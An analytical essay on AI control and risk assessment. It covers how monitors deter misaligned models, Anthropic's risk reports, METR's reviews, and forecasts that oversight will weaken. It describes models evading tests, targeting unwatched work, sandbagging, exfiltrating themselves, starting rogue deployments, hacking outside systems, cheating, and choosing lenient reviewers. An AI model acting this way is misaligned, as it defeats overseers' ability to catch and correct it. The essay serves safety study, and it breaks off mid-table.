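A strategic assistant would choose a lower rate. If it can't distinguish tests from real use, and gains only from flaws that reach real use, its best rate is about one in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it inserts about ten flaws in real use. With 2,000 tests, its best rate would be about one in 2,000, so it would still pass 37% of the time but insert only about five flaws. More tests would make this assistant insert fewer flaws without making it more likely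 to be caught, so a developer that counted only the models it caught would underestimate the benefit of its tests.

If the assistant can instead wait for a sign that could appear only in real use, extra tests make no difference. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into such simple models, which may leave out the feature that matters most in reality.

Deterrence depends on what the model has to lose. If a check catches 90% of attempts, an attempt is worthwhile only if the model would gain more than nine times as much from success as it would lose by being caught. A model that loses nothing by being caught has no reason to hold back at any catch rate below 100%. Waiting is also risky for the model, because the developer may retrain or replace it before a good opportunity comes. Frequent replacement could therefore push a misaligned model to act early, while it is less capable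 and easier to catch. But a model that expects to be replaced soon also has less to lose from being caught.

Suppose monitors watch 90% of an agent's work closely, so that an attempt there causes 27.5 units of harm, while an attempt in the unwatched 10% causes 1,000. An agent that misbehaves at random causes about 125 units per attempt, as before, while a strategic agent that picks the unwatched work causes 1,000. If the developer extends monitoring to 95% of the work, the random agent's average falls to about 76 units, but the strategic agent still causes 1,000. Similarly, removing half of the opportunities at random halves the number of careless accidents, but a patient model needs only one good opportunity. Against such a model, the developer gains most by finding the least watched places and either monitoring them or removing the agent's access.

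Some evidence suggests that current models prefer lighter scrutiny. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a way to report their own misbehaviour, such as changing an answer to suit a hint. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that called for it. No model reported its misbehaviour as highly severe, and one described a highly severe case as minor. When the researchers pressed the models to report and offered several reviewers, most chose an AI or a junior person and almost none chose the most senior one.

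This is weaker than evidence that models move harmful work to unwatched places. A considerate employee might also choose a junior reviewer for a minor fault, and the models gave efficiency as their reason. Golchin and Wetter doubt that explanation because the instructions didn't mention efficiency and the choices matched how strict the reviewers were likely to be. Either way, a developer that lets an agent choose its own reviewer will probably get less scrutiny than it planned.

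### What restrictions cost

A machine with no connections and no permissions can do almost no harm, but it is also almost useless. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe. They point out that developing only AI as capable as that of 2010 would be very safe, but the tax would be so high that many developers would refuse to accept it. A restriction also gives no protection if staff switch it off because it slows them down.

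Some restrictions reduce an agent's reach and opportunities with almost no effect on its work. For example, an agent that summarises invoices doesn't need permission to pay them, so the developer can remove that permission. Removing access that the agent does use interferes more with its work.

Extra checks use computing power and also stop more harmless actions, because an action goes ahead only if every check passes it. Three independent checks that each wrongly stop 2% of harmless actions would together stop about 5.9% of them. Adding checks that share a weakness can therefore make the agent more annoying to use without lowering the minimum rate at which dangerous actions get through.

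The model can help a developer decide whether a restriction is worthwhile. With three checks, a 2% chance of shared failure and a cap of 1,000, halving the cap reduces the expected loss by about 10.5 units per attempt. If the lower cap also prevents one unit of useful work a year, it is worthwhile when the developer expects more than about one attempt every ten years. This threshold is easier to discuss than an exact attempt rate, because people who disagree about the rate may still agree on whether it is above the threshold.

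Expected loss can be a poor guide when the worst case is a disaster. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 units and a certain loss of 10 have the same expected loss, but a company that couldn't survive losing 1,000 would be sensible to pay extra to reduce the most it could lose. The case for doing so is stronger when the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

### Which inputs are measured and which are guesses

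A developer can measure some of these inputs in an afternoon, while others may stay unknown for years.

| Input | What a developer can measure | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The permissions it has granted | Whether the agent could gain more, as OpenAI's agents did |
| Opportunities | Known kinds of risky occasion in its logs | Kinds that nobody has thought of |
| Chance of an attempt | Misbehaviour in tests and in reviewed work | The rate for a model that hides or waits |
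| Harm rate | Damage in past incidents and in exercises | How fast the next model will work |
| Detection time | How long staff take to notice staged violations | How long concealed misbehaviour would last |
| Response time | How long staff take to stop an agent in unannounced drills | Whether they would act as fast on an ambiguous alert |
| Shared failure | How often checks miss the same known examples | How often a capable model could defeat them all |
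| Lost usefulness | Work completed with and without a restriction | The value of uses that nobody has tried yet |

Measuring shared failure normally requires examples with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made a mistake together, and we can tell without knowing the right answer. The method gives only a minimum for shared mistakes, because it cannot distinguish two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right. It would also miss a model that conceals something consistently, because that model's answers would not contradict each other.

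The chance of an attempt is the least reliable input, and the estimated loss is proportional to it. If one expert expects an attempt every ten years and another expects one every 10,000 years, their estimates of the loss differ 1,000-fold. They can still agree on how to rank safeguards, because the attempt rate cancels out when they compare safeguards against the same attempts. For the example monitor that misses one attempt in ten, halving the cap saves more than four times as much as halving the response time, whichever expert is right. The ranking can change if a safeguard also affects how often or where the model makes an attempt, and developers have very little data on that.

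## Developers' risk reports and their outside reviews

Nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will attempt something harmful, but a developer that keeps using the model has to act on an estimate. Anthropic publishes its estimates, and the reasoning behind them, in risk reports. METR, whose staff helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, has reviewed several of these reports and published its own assessment of four companies in May 2026.

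### From safety cases to risk reports

Operators of nuclear plants and railways often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how an AI developer could write a safety case about scheming, the covert pursuit by an AI system of aims its developer did not intend. The developer could argue that the model cannot scheme, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, or that control measures would prevent the harm even if the model tried to get around them. Evidence that the model's aims are good could also support the case. Balesni and colleagues warned that nobody could yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

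A safety case based on a model's inability to cause harm gets weaker with each more capable model. A case based on control can still hold for a new model, but only if the developer has tested its safeguards against an opponent at least as capable as that model.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the report's argument covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and also future models within a stated scope. Anthropic showed METR and an internal stress-testing team the passages it had removed from the public version, and asked both whether the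 removals were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first full report under the company's current safety policy. In it, the company rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It argued that earlier models and the training process gave little reason to expect dangerous aims, that its tests had found none, and that the model was not capable enough to undermine those tests.

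By April, limited access was no longer a sufficient defence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, which staff used widely as an autonomous agent. The model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic considered, so the company could not rule those out by arguing that the model lacked access. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and acknowledged that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

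### The misalignment argument of August 2026

Anthropic made the argument more formal in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July. The main ones are Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data.

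Anthropic is mostly concerned with indirect harm, in which a model with a trusted role in an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Its example of the scale, given in February, was an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Anthropic considers eight pathways to such harm.

| Pathway | What the model would do |
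|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Put in less than full effort across a lot of safety research |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Sabotage a particular project or result |
| Code backdoors | Leave hidden weaknesses in software for a later misaligned model to use |
| Poisoned training data | Alter the data that shapes future models |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself to outside computers and run there |
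| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the company without permission |
| Undermining other developers | Interfere with research at another major AI company |
| Undermining governments | Interfere with decisions in a major government |

Anthropic divides the total expected harm into three parts. The main part is harm through these pathways from unintended misalignment. The other two are harm by any other route and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. Anthropic considers both low but offers little support for either judgment. For other routes, it argues largely that it thought carefully and found no further pathway that worried it as much. The break-ins that its own models committed during hacking exercises don't fit neatly into any of the eight pathways. They were not catastrophic, so they don't refute the list, but they show that models can do serious harm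 in ways that a list of pathways leaves out.

For the main part, Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment:

- Known misalignment is a bad tendency that staff have already seen, such as breaking a rule to finish a task.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment is a severe bad tendency that nobody has noticed, although it would affect the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment is also severe and unnoticed, but appears only in particular situations.

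The expected harm from each kind is a product of three factors. In simplified notation, the total is

$$\sum_k P_k \times H_k \times F_k,$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that the model has misalignment of kind $k$, $H_k$ is the catastrophic harm to expect from it if no safeguard intervenes, and $F_k$ is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop that harm. Anthropic rates the factors in words and supports the ratings with numbered claims.

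| Kind of misalignment | Is it present? ($P$) | Harm if nothing stops it ($H$) | Chance that safeguards fail ($F$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low in combination with $H$ (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

The argument depends on a different factor in each row. Known misalignment is certainly present, so Anthropic has to show that it does little damage. Pervasive misalignment could be disastrous, and Anthropic describes the resulting harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so the case depends mainly on such misalignment being absent, which is the hardest thing to establish about a model that might be hiding it.

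### What depends on covert capability

Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is not a factor in the formula, but most of the factors would be larger if the claim were false.

| Claim | Main reason Anthropic gives | If the models can hide misbehaviour well |
|---|---|---|
| 2: Known misalignment does little expected harm | The cases seen so far came from trying to complete a task, and none showed covert misalignment | Staff may have seen only the careless cases |
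| 3.1: Earlier models give no reason to expect pervasive misalignment | Staff would have noticed it in those models | Earlier models could have hidden it too, though they were less capable |
| 3.2: Deliberately misaligned models were easy to recognise | Their misbehaviour was not subtle | A more capable model could be subtler |
| 3.3: Training probably did not produce it | Signs would have appeared during training | The model could have behaved well during training |
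| 3.4: The alignment tests found none | The tests held up under stress-testing, including for evaluation awareness | The model could have recognised the tests |
| 4: Context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | Similar reasons to Claim 3, but weaker because the behaviour is rarer | The same problems apply, with fewer chances to notice anything |
| 5: Safeguards would probably stop the harm | Monitors would notice at least one of several attempts | They might notice none |

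Multiplying the factors as if they were unrelated can therefore give an answer that is too low. Suppose we are 90% sure that the models can't hide misbehaviour well. The numbers in this example are invented, and Anthropic doesn't use them.

| | Chance of pervasive misalignment | Chance that safeguards fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models hide things badly (90% likely) | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Models hide things well (10% likely) | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

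Weighting the two products by the likelihood of each case gives an average of 0.72%. More than 60% of that comes from the case in the second row, although that case has only a 10% chance of being true. Averaging each column first and then multiplying would give 0.5%, which is about 30% too low. The error arises because strong covert capability makes both misalignment harder to find and safeguards easier to defeat.

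Anthropic can test a model's covert capability, but a model that is good at hiding things might also hide that ability. The company's main answer is that models improve gradually, so a model only just able to deceive its overseers would probably make clumsy attempts first, and staff would catch some of them. In April, Anthropic considered a model that decides it must not be caught and so does nothing suspicious for months after release. It accepted that a clean record would not be enough to show that such a model was aligned, but thought that models up to Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to have adopted this strategy without earlier failures that gave a warning.

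The continuity argument is reasonable when each model is only slightly more capable than the last. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. The argument is also weaker if nobody reads the records where the clumsy attempts would appear.

The evidence about covert capability has become more worrying since the August edition. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control the content of its written reasoning far better than earlier models could. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. These findings suggest that a developer should measure covert capability again for each new model, because the previous model's result may no longer hold.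 Neither finding shows that a Claude model has strong covert capabilities.

Anthropic lists first among its limitations the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also lists sudden changes in ability or behaviour as models grow, more evaluation awareness than it has assumed, and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Each of the four could make Claim 1, or the clean results that rely on it, less trustworthy.

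The August edition also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This is worth doing because an AI reviewer may find a gap in the reasoning that people missed. But its approval is only weak evidence against concealment, because a model hiding bad aims would have reason to approve.

### From a harmful attempt to a response

The part of the argument closest to control is in Claim 5. For most harms that staff could still reverse after discovering them, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would make many attempts, that many of these would happen where monitors check what models do, and that staff would notice at least one and then stop the harm.

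A mediocre monitor is much more useful against repeated violations than against a single one. If monitors cover 80% of a model's work and catch half of the violations there, each violation has a 40% chance of being caught.

| Attempts | Chance that staff notice at least one |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% |
| Ten attempts, each with an independent chance of being caught | 99.4% |
| Ten attempts, with a 20% chance that the model can defeat the monitors every time | About 80% |
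| Ten attempts, all outside the monitored surfaces | 0% |

The third row never exceeds 80%, however many attempts the model makes. The argument is therefore strong if the model misbehaves often and carelessly, but weak if the model knows where the monitors are or how to mislead them. A patient model might also make only one attempt.

The incidents of 2026 support the first step for the models involved. OpenAI's agents sent tens of thousands of messages, and the known break-ins by Claude models happened in seven separate runs. But repetition did not lead to quick discovery. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed by then happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The office argues that nothing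 in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

That criticism seems fair for the hacking exercises, because Anthropic had stored the transcripts without reviewing them closely enough. It is less clearly fair for everyday internal use, which this part of Claim 5 concerns and where Anthropic runs more of its monitoring. Still, the monitoring of internal use has had gaps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi discusses a case from the August edition in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

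The third step needs monitors that recognise misbehaviour, but Anthropic's new chain-of-thought monitors failed to do so when it tested them on the Mythos 5 incident. The fourth step needs staff to act on a warning, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June. If each of the four steps had a 90% chance of working, all four would work only about 66% of the time.

The chain also leaves out three situations that Anthropic treats separately:

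- Diffuse sandbagging may never produce a single action that a monitor would flag. Anthropic argues that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and that staff might still catch it.
- Some harm is irreversible, so noticing it afterwards is too late. Anthropic thinks the likeliest routes are a model copying itself out of the company or setting up a rogue deployment inside it, and expects to stop either before it led to catastrophe.
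- Outside customers run models where Anthropic can see less. It considers catastrophic harm less likely there than inside the company, partly because it expects customers to use the models less and more conservatively, but rates its chance of stopping such harm only "somewhat likely".

Sandbagging is probably the weakest of these. Auditors in the planted-secret experiments often failed to recognise sabotaged research even when they knew it might be present, and a model that only put less effort into safety research would leave even less evidence.

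### Why the rating rose

On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the system card released with its model Mythos 5. The summary had described the alignment risk as "low", and the company changed this to "very low" to match the main text. Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in the August edition.

According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It had not discovered a model with a hidden plan, and it wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the incidents to an operational security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults were forms of misalignment that Anthropic had described in earlier system cards,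 but they led to worse behaviour than its tests had revealed.

The incidents also weakened the argument about unknown misalignment. Anthropic had reasoned that its training was unlikely to produce severe misalignment by accident and that staff would probably notice if it did. After the attack on Hugging Face, it was less confident that only deliberate training could make a model behave so badly. When it published the August edition, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by UK AISI.

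Anthropic discovered the most instructive case too late for the change of rating to reflect it fully. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, which staff found out only in August. Anthropic therefore wrote its February report on Opus 4.6 without knowing about the most serious incident involving that model. The conclusion might have been the same, since the break-in was far from catastrophic. But part of the evidence for the "very low" rating was that nobody had seen behaviour of this kind, and the company's records already contained an example.

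### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR (2026) had raised a related worry in March. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It suspected that similar misbehaviour had gone undetected, and the January break-in later turned out to be a much more serious case of undetected misbehaviour. METR was more confident in its risk assessment because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

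In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

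In the terms Balesni and colleagues proposed in 2024, METR accepted the argument from inability but was unconvinced by the arguments from control and alignment. METR's agreement is therefore much less reassuring about the future than it first sounds. Models will become more capable, and if safeguards have not improved enough by then, the main reason for METR's agreement will no longer hold.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If the methods could easily miss it, a rating of "low" is weak evidence, like a clean result from an audit that catches few problems. The change from "very low" to "low" is slight evidence that the methods can give a worse rating when one is due. But public incidents prompted that change, and a model that hid its behaviour would not cause such incidents.

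The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies have good reasons to keep some details of their monitoring secret, since publishing a weakness might help a person or a model exploit it. But this secrecy makes outside reviewers more important, because they are the only independent people who can tell whether the withheld passages strengthen or weaken the argument.

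Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check its claims against other records. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

METR got much more access for its next review, which concerned whether AI was speeding up AI research to a dangerous degree. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February section on this subject did not adequately support its conclusion. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and the private version of its report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right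 to disclose any redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

The November review agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which the company defines as progress at twice the pace it had before AI sped it up. Anthropic had reported in August, with less confidence than before, that its models had not reached the threshold. This disagreement about the threshold is more useful to a regulator than the agreement that the risk is low, because a threshold is supposed to trigger action before the risk becomes high.

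### The Frontier Risk Report

Outsiders cannot tell from one developer's report whether that developer's problems are typical. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

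METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent can take, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. A company can be safe if any one of the three is missing, but it is in a better position if it doesn't have to depend on the same one every year.

The agents' abilities were already considerable. METR (2026) describes a test in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and notes that they can complete versions that would take a person weeks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, adds that agents scored about 72% on a test of subversion, compared with about 90% for human experts.

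To assess motive, METR examined 44 documented incidents of misalignment. It plotted each by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended and by how deceptive it had been. An agent can overreach without deceiving anyone, for example by breaking out of its sandbox and reporting that it did so. It can also deceive the user by inventing a test result, perhaps without exceeding its permissions. According to URIBurner, 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

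These 44 incidents, like those of July, don't show how often agents misbehave. They also leave out any case that an agent successfully concealed, so agents may be more deceptive than these incidents suggest.

The figures for opportunity have a similar weakness. According to URIBurner's summary, monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. But that rate applies only to work that the monitors read, and it could be much lower for misbehaviour that differs from the scenarios.

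METR, an outside AI safety group, took part in a red-teaming exercise that an Anthropic employee had initiated inside the company, and included findings from it in the report. In October, METR announced that a pilot exercise at OpenAI had found several new vulnerabilities in that company's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

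METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust, so the company could probably have found and shut one down with a determined effort. It expected agents to be able to make them substantially more robust within months.

The attack on Hugging Face began less than two months after METR published this conclusion, and partly fits it. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment from the start, but they could not keep their access to Hugging Face's servers once that company responded. OpenAI itself responded so slowly that the agents did not need to be robust. A deployment may do a lot of harm before anyone starts to investigate it, even if it could not withstand an investigation.

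METR openly acknowledges how much its work depended on the companies' goodwill. Under the agreements, the companies could not veto the final report, an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could redact their own non-public information. METR mentioned these redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. In some cases it also left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

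Any participant could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. METR stands by its conclusions and tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

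## Expert views on whether control can keep up with capability

METR's reviewers accepted Anthropic's low risk rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so a lot depends on whether safeguards improve as fast as the models do. No experiment can settle this in advance, so for now there are only forecasts from people who study the problem, and they disagree.

### Interviews about the future of oversight

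For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at UK AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They examined five sources of evidence for auditing models, monitoring them and investigating incidents.

| Source of evidence | Why it helps today | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Some harmful actions are obvious to anyone who sees them | Models recognise tests, and their work becomes harder for people to judge |
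| Chain of thought | Models reason in text that people can read | New designs could reason in internal states that nobody can read |
| Internal activity | Researchers can link some of it to concepts they understand | Models could develop concepts that people don't have |
| Memory | Agents store notes and exchange messages as text | Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep learning between sessions |
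| Honesty training | A model trained to be open may admit what it did | The honesty might not carry over from training to real use |

The central finding of UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* is a forecast that the foundations of current oversight "are likely to erode, absent effective intervention". The study describes existing techniques as largely working well on today's systems. In a personal comment on the study, Taylor writes that researchers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, or find a hidden aim that the model is aware of. Taylor's assessment is somewhat more optimistic than AuditBench's results suggest.

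The study lists more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. A long list can support a confident forecast even when each item on it is doubtful. If twenty problems each had only a 5% chance of happening, and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The problems on the list aren't independent, because several share causes, such as larger training runs. Shared causes make it more likely that none of the problems happens, but also more likely that several sources of evidence fail together.

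Interviews are a good way to collect reasons, because company staff know things they haven't published and the people who build a method often know best how it could break. But 25 interviews can't measure how fast oversight is weakening. The experts read many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 25 independent observations would be, and people who choose to work on oversight may worry about it more than most. The probabilities are UK AISI's own. "Likely", for example, means a 55–75% chance that a problem becomes as severe as stated before AI can do all AI research. The ratings don't cover systems far more capable than people.

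Evidence since May, such as GPT-6 Astra's control over its written reasoning, fits the forecast for the chain of thought, which the study considers the most informative source. Many researchers had expected this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". One co-author, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, has since warned that alignment is not keeping pace with capability and that models are quickly becoming harder to monitor, according to the newsletter *AI 185 preference cascade*.

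The experts disagreed about whether designs with unreadable reasoning will replace today's designs, and whether we can learn much from tests that tempt a model to misbehave. They also disagreed about whether monitoring and blocking a model's actions will be enough to prevent harm. If it is, developers could lose the ability to read a model's chain of thought and still be fairly safe. Otherwise, they need much better evidence that the model's aims are good before they use it.

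Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers state which properties of a model their safety arguments rely on, and keep measuring them. Otherwise, Taylor warns, the arguments could "silently expire". They also recommend leaving the most informative sources of evidence out of training, so that a model doesn't learn to look good on them. Neither step requires a scientific breakthrough, so the recommendations are useful even to readers who doubt the study's probability estimates.

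### The case that better security will be enough

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argued that AI should be seen as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society without being a separate species. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), written after the attack on Hugging Face, they applied this view to the summer's incidents.

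They agree with security professionals that the incidents were mainly security failures. They write that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that OpenAI had not put adequate protections in place. They don't think thirty-year-old security methods will be enough for future agents. They want more research on control, more work to turn existing research into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They would also make companies legally liable for what their agents do. They are "cautiously optimistic" that, with these investments, control can keep pace with capability.

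They also think that extra money would do more good in control than in alignment. The incidents give this some support, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had left out fairly basic precautions, which are cheap compared with finding out how to give a model good aims. But the argument gets weaker once companies have taken the cheap steps. In the simple formula for expected loss, halving the chance of an attempt has the same effect as halving the harm from one, so the better investment is whichever costs less to do. Nobody has good estimates of those costs for the next generation of models.

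Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing models, which is when the attack on Hugging Face happened. They say they also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly models could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity. They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and this mistake matters most for their present argument. If companies didn't adopt known measures before, anyone who forecasts that control will keep up has to explain why companies will adopt them now. Kapoor and Narayanan's answer is liability and standards for how companies run themselves, which depends on governments acting.

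Some experts think they were right to predict that agents' misbehaviour would become public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This suggests that future problems will also give some warning. But the known cases are good evidence only about clumsy misbehaviour.

Much of the disagreement is about how capable AI could become. Kapoor and Narayanan regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", as oliviahelens points out in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to their 2025 essay. If no AI ever gets far ahead of people who have good tools and AI assistance, engineers can keep improving control indefinitely. If one does, the success of safeguards on weaker models may be little evidence that they will work on it.

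### Whether control only buys time

Redwood Research, a leading proponent of control, writes in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* that the approach "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs". Control relies on people and weaker AI models that the developer can trust to check the more capable model. Once that model becomes too much more capable than its checkers, they miss misbehaviour, and the developer can no longer tell how much they miss. This practical limit is separate from the proof that no procedure can judge every possible program.

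Redwood Research nevertheless thinks that the time is worth buying, for these reasons:

- The first models that are dangerous enough to need control may also be able to speed up safety research a great deal. If safeguards hold for a while, developers can get useful research even from a model with bad aims.
- A developer that catches a model trying to cause a disaster has clear evidence of a serious problem, so a decision to shut down becomes far more likely. Redwood therefore counts catching the model as a success.
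- Control is easier to test than alignment. A red team can look for the worst that a model could do, whereas a model that behaves well in an alignment test might be behaving well only because of the test.

Redwood acknowledges that a developer's tests could be wrong, so if they put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood thinks the real chance would be more like 5% to 20%. Safeguards that leave a risk of that size are still far better than none, but a company would be foolish to report the risk as 1%.

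In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth objects that control research deals only with deliberate deception by the first very useful AIs and isn't meant to work on more powerful ones. He thinks this is a small part of the total risk, so even complete success would change little. But a small risk may still be worth targeting if it takes little effort to reduce, and people won't get the chance to deal with more powerful AIs if an earlier one causes a catastrophe.

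The value of that time also depends on how developers use it. If they build stronger models, control will fail sooner. If they use AI to do safety research, somebody has to check that research, and Shenoy and colleagues' auditors were poor at spotting sabotage. The difficulty of checking seems a more serious problem than the size of the slice, because it affects the main benefit Redwood hopes for.

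Partial safeguards might make people take more risks. The blog post *AI control may increase existential risk* compares control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the largest ones. People feel safe and build closer to the river, so the next large flood does more damage.

Whether the dam does more harm than good depends on how much people build. Suppose 100 houses stand by the river, and owners rebuild after each flood. In a century, ten small floods destroy 10 houses each and two large floods destroy half the houses each, so the total loss is 200. A dam that stops the small floods cuts the loss to 100. If people then build more houses, the dam is still worth having until there are more than 200, because the two large floods would then destroy more houses than all twelve floods did before.

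Developers may give an AI agent more freedom to act because monitors haven't found any misbehaviour. Claude Code has already moved slightly in this direction by asking users for approval less often, though this may well be justified because its automated check blocked obvious dangers better than users did. A developer can guard against false confidence by basing the agent's freedom on how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed, as well as on how often they seem to work.

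### A model of the race between evasion and oversight

AI will probably get better at both evading monitors and building them, and it's hard to work out by verbal reasoning alone which effect will be larger. EleutherAI, an AI research group, has tried to answer this with a dynamical model, a set of equations for how quantities change over time. The model describes the AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI. In the model, cooperative labour makes future systems easier to oversee, uncooperative labour makes them harder, and each tends to produce more of its own kind.

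The main variables are:

- $u$, the uncooperative share of AI labour, which starts at 5%.
- $\ell$, leakage, the share of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative systems.
- $r$, how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. EleutherAI's central estimate is that they do equally well, so $r=1$.
- $f$, the share of uncooperative behaviour that developers have both noticed and fixed.

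If we leave out human labour and assume that every fix turns uncooperative work into cooperative work, the share in the next generation is roughly

$$u_{\text{next}} = \frac{(1-f)\,[\ell(1-u)+ru]}{(1-u)+ru}.$$

Suppose leakage is 4% and developers fix 20% of the problems. Of 100 units of work, the 95 cooperative units leak 3.8 uncooperative ones and the 5 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, for a total of 8.8. Fixing a fifth of these leaves about 7, so the uncooperative share rises from 5% to 7%, and it keeps rising until it settles at about 14%. The table shows the results for other inputs, which are illustrative and not EleutherAI's.

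| Example | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
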